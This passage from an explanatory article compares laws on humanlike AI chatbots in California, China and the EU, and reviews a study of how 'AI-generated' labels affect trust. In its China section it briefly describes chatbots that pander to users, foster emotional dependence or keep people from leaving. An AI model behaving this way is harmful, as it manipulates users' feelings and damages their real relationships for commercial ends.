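Some of these rules address children's engagement with chatbots, bringing back a concern that California had dropped from SB 243. By default, operators must also switch off a chatbot's memory of previous conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

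A chatbot can still say "I", have a name and talk in a friendly way to a child. It could answer "I found three books about volcanoes", but not "I get sad when you leave". The law also doesn't require a chatbot to deny having feelings, so a developer could have it say that the question is unsettled, a stock answer that Marks and colleagues list.

The rules for children could affect adults as well. An operator must either determine users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone. A company that doesn't want to check ages might make its chatbot less emotional for all its Californian users. A company that excludes children would still have to check ages but would avoid most of the other duties. Eichen and Leong expect age checks on apps to rely largely on information passed on by the phone's operating system, which would make it easier to keep a separate, more expressive chatbot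 for adults.

### China

China's rules are the most explicit about humanlike design. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public that simulate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that customer service, work assistants and educational tools fall outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction. A work assistant can therefore have a name and a cheerful manner without falling under the rules.

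Providers must not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14. They must also tell all users that they are dealing with AI, not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this message prominently, for instance in a pop-up window.

Latham & Watkins describe a further reminder, about time, as a duty towards users who seem dependent. But in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to anyone who has used a service continuously for more than two hours.

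Unlike the European disclosure duty, China's rules also restrict what providers may try to achieve with adults. A provider must not aim to replace people's social lives or make them dependent, or pander to users so much that it damages their real relationships. When someone asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. These rules address the commercial incentive that Robert described, but they will be hard to apply because deciding when friendliness has become excessive takes more judgement than counting pop-ups.

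City-Yuwa's translation includes an article encouraging providers to expand such services in an orderly way, including companionship for older people, so the rules are not an attempt to eliminate humanlike personas. Fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering a service, which is likely to be a stronger deterrent.

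| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Effect for adults | Effect for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Disclosure, unless obvious | Same as for adults |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Disclosure, if people would be misled | Disclosure and regular reminders |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | None, if the operator has established that they are adults | Limits on claimed feelings, romance and use |
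| China's interim measures | In force | Disclosure and a ban on encouraging dependence | No virtual partners or relatives |

None of these laws bans humanlike personas for adults, although Hermans proposed a ban on chatbots that present themselves as an "I". Legislators have mostly allowed such personas while trying to prevent deception, dependence and harm to children.

### Whether disclosure weakens the social response

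Disclosure should help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, but its benefit to those who already know is less clear. Richard Dawkins knew that Claude was a machine and still wrote that he forgot it, so a notice at the start of his conversations would have given him no new information. The EU's exception for obvious cases and California's reasonable-person test both leave out users like him.

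Labelling an AI as an AI rather than a human made Kleinert's participants feel less close to it. That comparison probably overstates the effect of a legal notice on most chatbot users, because they don't start out believing that ChatGPT is a person.

Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested whether humanlike cues still matter when people know the speaker is AI. They showed 536 people in China a video about sleep and health, presented by an AI character. The video paused to let viewers choose a response, and every version carried an "AI-generated" label. One version had a more realistic character, more gestures and more personal language, but the health advice was the same.

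Viewers of the more humanlike version reported a stronger sense of social presence, so the label did not cancel the effect of the cues. The cues had no significant direct effect on trust in the health information. However, Huo and colleagues calculated a significant indirect effect, in which people who felt more social presence tended to find the speaker more credible, and those who found the speaker more credible tended to trust the information more. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect on social presence, because participants answered all the questions at the same time, and people who already trusted the advice may have rated the speaker more favorably for that reason.

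The experiment can't show how much the label reduced people's responses, because everyone saw a version with one. The two versions also differed in length, and each person watched only one video. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to vary both the notice and the persona, then follow people through repeated conversations. A reminder after two hours might interrupt someone who had lost track of time, or people might close it like any other pop-up.

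Companies also have little reason to make such notices memorable, since such reminders made the American participants in *CompanionSim* like chatbots less. That may explain why California requires its notice to be "clear and conspicuous". Adam's Law depends less on a child noticing or remembering a disclosure, because it also requires operators to try to prevent the chatbot from claiming feelings.
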